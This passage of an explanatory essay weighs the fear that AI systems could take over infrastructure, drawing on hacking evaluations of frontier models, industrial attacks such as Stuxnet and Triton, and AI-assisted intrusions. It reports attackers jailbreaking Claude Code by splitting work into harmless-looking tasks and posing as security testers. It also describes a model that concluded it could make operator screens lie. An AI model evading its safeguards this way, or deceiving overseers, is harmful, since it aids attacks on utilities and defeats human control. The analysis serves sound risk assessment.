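The six-step argument is also a story in which each event leads to the next, and people can misjudge how likely such stories are. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a 31-year-old woman who is single and outspoken, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second. But the second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. This error is called the conjunction fallacy, a conjunction being a claim that two or more things are all true.

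They also asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the coming year. They asked others how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people in the same period. People gave the earthquake version higher estimates, although an earthquake is only one of the ways such a flood could happen. Naming a cause makes the flood easier to picture.

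People could make the same error with "a cyberattack will black out a city next year" and "an AI system that has learned to write code will break into a power company, take over its equipment and black out a city next year". The second can't be more likely than the first, but it may feel more likely. No known study has tested such a pair. People make the error less often when researchers ask for numbers of cases, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. Tversky and Kahneman reported this themselves. Later critics, notably the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, argued that much of the apparent error comes from how people understand the word "probable".

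The arithmetic can be shown with invented numbers. Suppose that steps 1 and 2 are certain and that steps 3 to 6 each have a probability of 0.5. Suppose also that the steps are independent, meaning that whether one of them holds makes no difference to the chances of the others. The probability that all four hold is then

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

or 1 in 16. Someone who thinks each step is as likely as not, and feels the same about the whole story, has overestimated it by a factor of eight.

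A sceptic who stops at 0.0625 can make the opposite mistake, by leaving out delegated control. Suppose that an owner gives an AI system control with probability 0.4, independently of the other steps. The calculation becomes:

- The system gets control by breaking in (steps 3 and 4): 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- It gets control by at least one of the two routes: 1 − (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.55
- It also acts without instructions, and people can't stop it (steps 5 and 6): 0.55 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1375

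The answer has more than doubled even though each step in the original argument is as likely as before, so a low probability for one route does not mean the outcome is unlikely.

The other weak assumption is that the steps are independent. An AI system skilled enough to break into a utility unnoticed might also be able to work out how the controllers operate and hide its actions from the staff. The correct method is to multiply the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. If step 4 rises to 0.8 once step 3 has happened, and step 6 rises to 0.8 once the others have, the break-in route alone comes to 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.16. The result can also fall, because a clumsy break-in could alert the operators and make it easier for them to disconnect the system, which would make step 6 less likely.

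If four claims each have a probability of 0.5, the probability that all four are true can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, depending on how the claims are related. So the fact that the fear can be split into six steps is not evidence that it is far-fetched. Judging the fear requires checking each step and how the steps are related.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

A person can also fear something without thinking it likely. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic summarised studies in which people rated hazards, from bicycles to nuclear weapons, on many qualities. Many of the ratings were correlated and formed two groups. He called the first dread, which was high for hazards that people felt they couldn't control, had not chosen to be exposed to and thought could kill many at once. The second was unfamiliarity, which was high for hazards that were new, hard to observe or poorly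 understood by science.

Nuclear power scored high on both dread and unknown risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked it as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while risk experts ranked it 20th. The experts' judgements closely followed the number of deaths each hazard caused in a year, but lay people's judgements also depended heavily on dread.

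An AI system that took over a power grid would seem to fit both descriptions, because it would affect a whole region at once, customers could not opt out, and most of them could not see how it worked. But Slovic did not include AI among his hazards. Brauner and colleagues borrowed his method of having people rate a technology on several scales, and so did *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), which compared Germany and China. The German study with experts had no scale for dread or unfamiliarity, so it can't show how AI would compare with nuclear power. The closest study that Brauner and colleagues cite is a 2015 one on cloud computing by Gianfranco Elena and Christopher Johnson, in which lay people were more likely than experts to feel a general dread of unfamiliar or abstract technological threats.

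In the German data, lay people who saw more risk in AI also tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Among experts, the correlation was weaker, at −0.30. Petrova explains this by the affect heuristic, the habit of judging both risk and benefit from one overall feeling about a thing. That is plausible, but a correlation can't rule out that people weighed the two separately and had reasons for both answers.

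A stronger test of whether fear makes people expect AI to take control would compare how much they fear AI with how likely they think that outcome is. Lay people who saw more risk thought the statements more likely to come true, as did those who saw more benefit, but the correlations were only 0.21 and 0.14 respectively. This suggests that how dangerous AI seems to people explains little of what they expect it to do. However, perceived risk is not the same as fear, and the figures are averages over statements on subjects from health to war.

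Dread can be reasonable. Slovic argued that lay people care about things that a count of yearly deaths leaves out, such as whether the people at risk agreed to the risk and how bad the worst case could be. Someone could put the chance of an AI system taking over the water supply at 1 in 1,000 and still fear it more than a burst pipe, which is far more likely but far less harmful.

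## From writing code to breaking into computers

Step 3 is the claim that an AI system that can write code can also break into computers. At the start of 2026 this was only partly true of the best AI models. They could write good programs and spot flaws in other people's, but they could rarely use those flaws to break in. By December two models had broken into a well-secured test network without human help.

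### What an intruder has to do

A programmer decides what a program should do and then makes it do that. If a water company's customers enter their meter readings on a web page, for example, the programmer has succeeded when the page accepts a reading and stores it with the right account. An intruder studies the same page for something the programmer overlooked, such as an entry that makes the server misbehave. Security specialists call such a mistake a vulnerability. To find one, the intruder has to work out what the programmer took for granted, often without seeing the code.

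A vulnerability is of little use by itself, and many only crash the program. An intruder also needs an exploit, which is code or input that uses the flaw to do something the owner never allowed, such as running the intruder's commands. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills because a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

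A working exploit may give an intruder access to only one computer, which may hold nothing of interest. The intruder then has to learn how the network is laid out, find passwords or more flaws, and move from machine to machine without alerting the staff. A mistake may set off an alarm and end the connection, whereas a programmer whose code fails can try again. But intruders who steal an employee's password may not need a software flaw or much programming skill.

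An AI model can be much better at finding software flaws than at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was good at finding flaws but almost never managed to exploit them unaided. In several hundred attempts, it turned flaws it had found in the Firefox web browser into working exploits only twice. The same experiment with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, produced 181 working exploits. Mythos Preview still failed at times, for example when it found a flaw in a program that keeps customers' software apart on shared cloud computers but couldn't produce a working exploit for it.

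### Where Mythos Preview's ability came from

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to do this. They say the ability emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives much the same explanation. This explanation is close to the lay inference from writing code to breaking into computers, but it adds reasoning and autonomy, both of which an intruder needs to get through a long series of steps.

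Outsiders can't check how Anthropic trained the model. A model can also learn about hacking without special training, because the text it learns from probably includes a lot of writing by security researchers. Some indirect evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compared progress on hacking and software tasks. AISI had estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and figures from the research non-profit METR implied a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. The similar rates fit the idea that one skill leads to the other, but they would also be similar if companies were working hard on both.

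Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that the model's skill at exploits was one of the main reasons. They worried most about its ability to combine exploits into complete attacks. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. Over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired.

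The company therefore gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could look for flaws in their own systems first. In October 2026 it expanded a separate programme that gives qualifying security professionals its strongest models with fewer restrictions.

Calling a product too dangerous to release also advertises it, so outside checks of the company's claims matter. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit development, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.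 Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

### Thirty-two steps through a company network

An attack involves more than a flaw in one program, so AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attack and defence. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers. A model has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

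In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported an early result of 2 completions in 10 attempts for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Later in May, AISI reported 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 in 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

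Ten attempts are too few to measure precisely how much the newer version had improved. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide more than a third of the time. But the newer version also completed a second range, focused on industrial systems, which the earlier version had not.

A small gain in reliability can also make a large difference over 32 steps. Suppose a model had the same chance of success at every step and could not retry, so a single failure ended the attack. To finish 30% of its attempts, it would need about a 96.3% chance of success at each step, because 0.963 multiplied by itself 32 times is about 0.3. To finish 60%, it would need about 98.4%. Real steps differ in difficulty and models can retry, but the arithmetic helps explain how a model can go from never finishing an attack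 to finishing often without becoming much better at any one step.

The test was easier than a real attack. The model started with access to the network, which had no active defenders and lacked the usual defensive software, and it faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

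### A network that AISI expected to hold

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, that the new range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. A model had to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password, which would give it control of the research department's Windows computers.

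According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

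This is the strongest evidence for step 3, because the models had to find their own way in. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get them to do. The range ran automatic protection software, but no security team was watching, and one of Windows' protections was off for technical reasons. Help Net Security reports that AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the computers at the edge of the network. AISI still regards the result as a minimum, because larger budgets, better tools or a human guide could improve it.

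Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's authority on computer security, said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-secured organisation or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports that he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. His caveats therefore offer little reassurance to a company with neither a security team nor good security controls.

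### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for hacking ability. The company's Preparedness Framework sets out which abilities call for which protections. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of these things:

- find previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and build working exploits for them, without human intervention
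- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and tied the finding to advances in both coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra was the first model to receive it. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High, the level below.

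Astra scored 100% on a test of building exploits for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so the company built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that second test, Astra discovered and used two flaws that no one had known about. In work led by security experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

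The "Critical" rating describes what Astra could do with the right tools and access. It doesn't mean that Astra has attacked critical infrastructure, and the evidence OpenAI published concerns browsers and operating systems. OpenAI graded its own model, although AISI's December result independently supports the second condition, at least on a simulated network.

OpenAI released Astra two days later but limited its advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In tests with prompts worded to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra failed to refuse the other 8.5%, and an attacker who can keep trying may need only one such failure.

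### People directing an AI system

The best-known real attack is older than any of these models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers chose the targets. They got around Claude's restrictions by splitting the work into small tasks that looked harmless and by telling Claude it was testing defences for a security company. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in only for a few important decisions. A few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

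Outside researchers doubted parts of this account. Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, found it hard to believe that attackers could get such reliable work from a model that often frustrated everyone else. Kevin Beaumont, another security researcher, objected that Anthropic had not published the technical traces other organisations would need to look for the same attackers, and that the methods it described were already well known. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

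The later test results make it more plausible that a model could do most of the work in an attack, but they can't show how much Claude did in this one. The 80–90% figure is still Anthropic's own estimate, and even if it is correct, it measures only Claude's share of the work. People wanted the information and decided whom to spy on, so the case supports step 3 but not step 5.

More recent cases are harder to judge. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate "AI-assisted" attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, but the term could cover anything from a chatbot that drafts a deceptive email to an agent that carries out most of the attack.

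### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

A model that can find flaws for an intruder can also find them for the owner to repair. According to Epoch AI, the number of serious flaws publicly recorded at 21 organisations, including users of Mythos Preview, was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Part of the increase may come from the money that Anthropic and others put into searching for flaws, and Epoch AI notes that earlier models might have found many of the same ones.

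Carlini and colleagues expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare the models to fuzzers, programs that feed software many random inputs to see what makes it fail. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard way of making software safer. The researchers also expect a difficult transition, in which attackers could have the advantage if AI companies release models carelessly.

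In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes Drew Breunig's less hopeful argument that if a model keeps finding flaws for as long as someone pays for it to search, defenders have to spend more on searching than attackers do. This argument assumes that the flaws don't run out. The single minor flaw in curl suggests that well-checked software can have few left, and when a shared program's maintainers repair a flaw, everyone who installs the new version benefits.

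Many owners don't install new versions promptly, though. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out that much real harm comes after developers have repaired a flaw, because some users haven't installed the repair and it shows attackers where to look. A skilled person used to need days or weeks to build an exploit from a published repair. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could do it by itself, faster and more cheaply. Haigh now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours and to disconnect old systems they can't repair or monitor.

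Defenders may not have long to prepare. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models could match the hacking skills of the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. In 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. AISI doesn't claim that open-weight models will match Mythos Preview as quickly.

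Defenders who can search their own code for flaws and install fixes quickly may well gain an advantage over attackers, but owners of old equipment could become less secure even if software in general becomes safer. There is no conclusive evidence so far on whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

### How far the inference holds

The public's inference from writing code to breaking into computers is a reasonable guide to where AI is heading, since the models that improved most at code, reasoning and autonomy also became much better at breaking in. But it is unreliable for judging any particular system. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, can write code, yet it failed every attempt at Zero Energy.

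The inference is weakest when it is extended to everything that runs on code. In all of AISI's tests, the model started with a connection to the network it was attacking, and some equipment has no such connection. The tests also don't establish whether a model could hide from people looking for it. Someone had given the model its goal, although agents have also broken into computers unprompted, which matters for step 5. The models that solved Zero Energy gained control of a research department's computers, which counts as access in the sense used here, but the range had no machinery for them to move.

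## From breaking into computers to controlling equipment

Step 4 is the claim that whoever has broken in controls the equipment. Past attacks mostly contradict it. Intruders who reached industrial computers usually interrupted operations for minutes or hours, and the few who did more had prepared for months or years. But much of that preparation went into learning how a particular plant worked, and in 2026 AI models began to do that part quickly.

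### Between the office and the machine

Suppose an intruder has taken over a computer in a water company's billing department and wants to run a pump. A careful company puts a firewall between its office and plant networks, with a buffer zone where the two exchange data, so no office computer connects directly to a controller. It may also install a one-way gateway, whose hardware can carry readings out of the plant but can't carry commands in. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, an advisory the US National Security Agency issued with four other agencies in August 2026, recommends both.

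In *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, Hammer cites a US Environmental Protection Agency finding that over 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic cybersecurity requirements. Some had never changed their default passwords, and others had left former employees' accounts open.

An intruder who reaches the plant network then has to understand equipment that may be unlike any other plant's. Robert Lee, chief executive of the industrial security company Dragos, told reporters in November 2026 that until about 2021 infrastructure varied greatly between countries and industries. A substation in Washington and one in Tokyo, for example, used different equipment and communication methods, so attackers had to build each destructive attack from scratch (HeadTopics, *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも 元米軍のセキュリティ専門家が警鐘*). This barrier was weakening before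 language models could help attackers overcome it. In April 2022, US agencies disclosed Pipedream, a set of attack tools that worked against controllers from more than one manufacturer.

An attacker needs some knowledge of the physical process as well as the equipment. Closing a valve quickly may burst a pipe in one plant and do no damage in another, depending on the length of the pipe and the speed of the water.

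Dangerous processes also have separate safety systems. Some are controllers that shut the plant down if the pressure or temperature gets too high. Others are purely mechanical, such as a spring-loaded relief valve that opens at a set pressure whatever the computers are doing. People can often run equipment by hand, too. According to Hammer, US federal rules require gas pipeline companies to practice this.

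### What past attackers achieved, and how long they prepared

The Aurora test gave clear proof that code can break a machine. In March 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, attacked a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator. A generator that feeds a grid has to turn in step with the grid's alternating current. The engineers' program opened the circuit breaker, let the generator drift out of step for a fraction of a second and closed the breaker again, so that the grid wrenched the generator back into step. The program repeated this several times over about three minutes, including pauses to inspect the damage. By the end, parts had flown off and the generator was smoking. But the engineers had chosen the generator, knew its controls and had access from the start, so the test doesn't show how hard it is to gain control of such a machine.

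Stuxnet, a malicious program that researchers discovered in 2010, is the best example of sustained control. Most researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has acknowledged it. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, whose control network had no internet connection, so the program travelled on USB sticks. It used four previously unknown flaws in Windows and acted only where it found the particular arrangement of controllers and motor drives at Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges from time to time and hid the changes from the operators. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Its makers needed detailed knowledge of the plant, and the New York Times reported that they rehearsed on centrifuges of the same type.

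The attackers who cut off electricity in Ukraine on 23 December 2015 had control for a much shorter time. That spring they had sent infected documents to staff at three regional power companies, then stolen passwords and studied the networks for six months or more. On the day, they used the companies' own control software to open circuit breakers, and about 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. They also wiped computers and disabled the devices that connected the control centres to the substations. Staff restored power by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. The computers took much longer to restore, and the companies worked without full remote control for months.

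A year later, on 17 December 2016, a program called Industroyer opened the breakers at a transmission substation north of Kyiv by sending commands in the substation's own protocols. The city lost about a fifth of its electricity supply for a little over an hour, until staff again restored it by hand. Joe Slowik, then at Dragos, concluded in 2019 that the attackers had also tried to disable the relays that protect the equipment from electrical faults, so that reconnecting the lines by hand could damage it. They had written a program specially for this, but mistakes in their code prevented it from working.

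In 2017, intruders attacked the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant with a program known as Triton. Those controllers have a key switch like the one described in the first section, and someone had left it in the position that allows remote programming. According to press reports, the intruders had been in the company's networks since 2014. But the safety controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down twice, as designed, and no one was injured. If the attack had worked, the plant would have kept running without that protection, and a second attack on the main controls could then have caused an explosion or a release of toxic gas.

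Stopping the largest fuel pipeline in the United States required none of this expertise. On 29 April 2021, criminals used an old remote-access account to get into Colonial Pipeline's office computers, and on 7 May they encrypted files there to demand a ransom. There is no evidence that they reached the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline down itself, fearing that the attack might spread, and restarted it five days later. The pipeline carried about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast, and petrol stations ran dry as drivers rushed to fill up. A year earlier, ransomware at another US gas company had spread from the office network into the control network, where it encrypted the screens that operators watch. The controllers still worked, and Hammer reports that the company never lost control.

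In Poland on 29 December 2025, attackers did a lot of damage to computers but almost none to the energy supply. They hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. At the wind and solar farms, they got in through poorly protected firewalls, used default passwords and corrupted the software inside some control devices. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, found that the grid operator lost contact with the farms but they kept producing electricity. At the heat and power plant, the attackers had been in the network for months, but security software stopped their data-wiping program and customers kept their heat.

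### Why stopping a machine is easier than running it

An intruder can disrupt a plant by creating just one condition that the equipment or its owner can't tolerate. Many plants shut down automatically when something goes wrong, so a clumsy attack may cause a shutdown that a skilful one would have avoided. NTV's *Yapay zekanın karanlık yüzü* (2026) notes that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected data and commands, so even a failed attack may interrupt them.

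Controlling equipment requires much more than disabling it. An intruder who wants to make a water tank overflow has to keep the pump running while deceiving the operators, but one who only wants to stop the pump can erase the controller's program and leave.

The longer an intruder needs to control equipment, the more likely staff also are to notice and take it back. If, for example, staff had a 20% chance of doing so each hour, the intruder would have an 80% chance of keeping control for one hour but only about a 0.5% chance of keeping it for a day (0.8^24 ≈ 0.005). Stuxnet's makers got around this by hiding what they were doing, which is one reason Stuxnet took so much work.

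Briefly disrupting physical equipment often takes hardly any skill. In November 2023, intruders displayed a message on a controller at a water pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The controller was connected to the internet and still had its factory password, widely reported to be 1111. The operators disconnected it and ran the station by hand. Two months later, in Muleshoe, Texas, attackers guessed a password and made a water tank overflow for 30 to 45 minutes.

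Such attacks became more serious in 2026. *Cyber Operations* (2026) describes an April warning from US agencies that a group with links to Iran had been disrupting American industrial controllers since March, partly by tampering with what operators saw on their screens. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that in the six months to October, attackers caused flooding and loss of water pressure at utilities in at least seven US states and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. No one has publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI. They are still relevant to the fear, because attackers can leave households without water even if they never gain lasting control of the equipment.

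Manual operation limits many attacks, but it depends on having enough trained people close to the equipment, and there might not be enough if hundreds of sites were attacked at once. It also can't restore a machine that an attacker has destroyed, as in the Aurora test. SANS, a security training company, describes an exercise in Tallinn called Locked Shields, in which national teams practise keeping a power grid running with an attacker already inside the system. Almost all the participants are military, and most don't work with industrial equipment in their normal jobs.

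Experts disagree about whether operators could regain control of an AI system used for cyber operations if it began acting against their wishes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports the answers of 111 US national security practitioners to this question, collected between April and July 2026. Of these, 48% said it depended entirely on implementation, 28% were somewhat confident that operators could regain control, and 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible. None were highly confident.

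### AI models on industrial test systems

AISI, which built the 32-step office network, also has a cyber range for operational technology, called Cooling Tower. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could not complete it, but AISI pointed out that the model got stuck on the office-computer parts of the range, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. In May, a newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so.

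If every step were equally difficult and a single failure ended the attempt, this version would need about an 84% chance of success at each of the seven steps to finish 30% of its attempts. Under the same assumptions, it would have needed 98.4% per step to get its result on the office network. The steps in Cooling Tower were therefore harder on average, or one was much harder than the rest, although AISI may also have divided the two attacks into steps of different sizes. In both tests, the model started with access, and no defenders tried to stop it.

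In an earlier experiment in summer 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, another US government laboratory, used Claude Sonnet 4 to recreate attacks on a simulated water treatment plant so that they could improve its defences. They estimated that this took three hours instead of several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. When one of the tools they had written for Claude failed to get past a Windows security feature, Claude found another known way around it. But the researchers were experts who had built many of Claude's tools in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that a beginner could have done the same.

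The strongest laboratory evidence for step 4 comes from Booz Allen Hamilton, a large US government contractor that sells security services. It tested two unnamed models in an isolated laboratory that resembled a factory and contained hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor and a robotic arm. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that the testers gave the models the boundaries of the networks and general directions, but no source code or engineering documents. The models achieved all eight objectives. In one run, a model got from the outer boundary of the network to the industrial control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found the robotic arm's programming interface, obtained administrator rights, worked out the arm's safety zones and limits of movement, and moved it.

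The models learned much of what an intruder needs to know about an unfamiliar plant by exploring its systems. One noticed a device sending the same unanswered request every second. It identified the device as a protective relay, which trips circuit breakers when it detects an electrical fault, and worked out how to impersonate the machine the relay was calling. Another model tried to take over the operators' display but changed the wrong version. When nothing happened, it looked up which version was in use and changed that one. It also found a server that was already logged in to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller it had identified, and could have used that server to send commands to all of them without breaking into each one.

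The model also concluded that it could use this server to "make the operator screens lie". Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that the model inferred this ability, and that nobody showed a real operator being deceived. People approved every exploit and every action that could have a physical effect. Booz Allen chose the objectives, and nobody has independently repeated the tests. Some defences also worked. In one run, a setting that allowed only local control stopped a model from starting a motor remotely. Moving an arm briefly, with no staff trying to take it back, is also a much smaller achievement than keeping control of it.

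The security company Frenos tested only whether AI models could plan attacks, giving 10 models information about industrial targets. The study became widely known after Sabin (2026) reported on it on 21 October in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*. The three best models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, while the best open-weight model did so in 36.2%. But the models didn't carry out any of these attacks on real infrastructure. Their plans sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have, and getting that access may be the hardest part of a real attack.

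Lasting control may also require a new program for the controller. A few years ago, language models were not very good at writing such programs. In 2024, Mohamad Fakih and colleagues raised the models' success rate from 47% to 72% with extra training and automatic checks that sent errors back to the model. Current models are much better programmers, but a program can pass such checks and still be wrong for the plant it runs in.

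### AI in real intrusions

The best-documented attempt on a real utility took place in Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several government organisations. In January the attacker reached the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, and told Claude to gather information about it. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. Claude itself identified a server connecting the office to the plant's systems as a valuable target. It then read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got into the control systems.

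Although Dragos sells protection against such attacks, it found that Claude had used familiar methods and added no new way of attacking industrial equipment. However, the attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems, and Claude supplied that knowledge. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) adds that Claude recommended the password attack before carrying it out. A password policy stronger than the factory default may have been all that kept the attacker out, or there may have been further barriers that Claude never reached.

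Other attackers have got closer to the machinery. In their August advisory, NSA and its partners warn that unidentified attackers are using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in the United States and disguising them as ordinary monitoring tools. The scripts use a public software library that can read and change a controller's memory. A program can start or stop a pump by changing that memory. The agencies say the attackers have both read and changed controllers' memory, and think they are preparing to disrupt critical infrastructure later. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. The agencies attribute the activity to human attackers who use AI to write their tools.

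As of early December 2026, there is no known confirmed case of an AI system controlling industrial equipment without the owner's permission. The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence about recent months than about earlier years, because investigations take time. For example, Dragos published its account of the January intrusion in May. Victims also don't report every attack, and a command that an AI system sends to a controller can look exactly like one from a person.

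### If expertise becomes cheap

This evidence can be read as showing that engineering barriers slow any attacker, human or AI. Claude failed to guess a password in Monterrey, and a single setting kept a motor from starting in Booz Allen's laboratory. Better models won't get commands through a gateway that can only carry data outwards, and a mechanical relief valve will open at its set pressure however well the intruder understands the plant.

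The other reading is that some of the barriers are only a shortage of experts. Unusual equipment and undocumented controller settings protect a plant because few people can understand them, and those people need time. In Booz Allen's tests, a single run combined work that used to require several specialists and several days. Most practitioners surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology expected AI to make attacks on poorly defended infrastructure faster, easier and more numerous, but not to invent wholly new ones. If preparing an attack takes days instead of six months, attackers can try many more plants, and some attempts will succeed even if most fail.

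Both readings can be right, because they apply to different barriers. A plant with one-way gateways, controllers locked against remote programming, mechanical safety devices and well-trained staff loses little protection when expertise becomes easier to get. A small utility may lose most of its protection if it was safe mainly because nobody had bothered to learn its equipment. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and Hammer writes that most are small and have no IT department. An AI-assisted intruder could probably disrupt many of them, but to keep control of one, the intruder would still have to stop the staff from switching the pumps to manual.

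## Physical control that people hand to AI systems

An owner who delegates control to an AI system gives it a set of commands it may send, so the system doesn't need to break in. The danger depends on which commands those are and what happens after a wrong one.

### Programs that call a robot's commands

Many robots come with software that accepts ready-made commands, such as "move the arm to this position" or "close the gripper". A programmer combines these commands in a short program, and the robot's own software works out how far to turn each motor. In *Code as Policies* (2022), Liang and colleagues at Google showed that a language model could write these programs.

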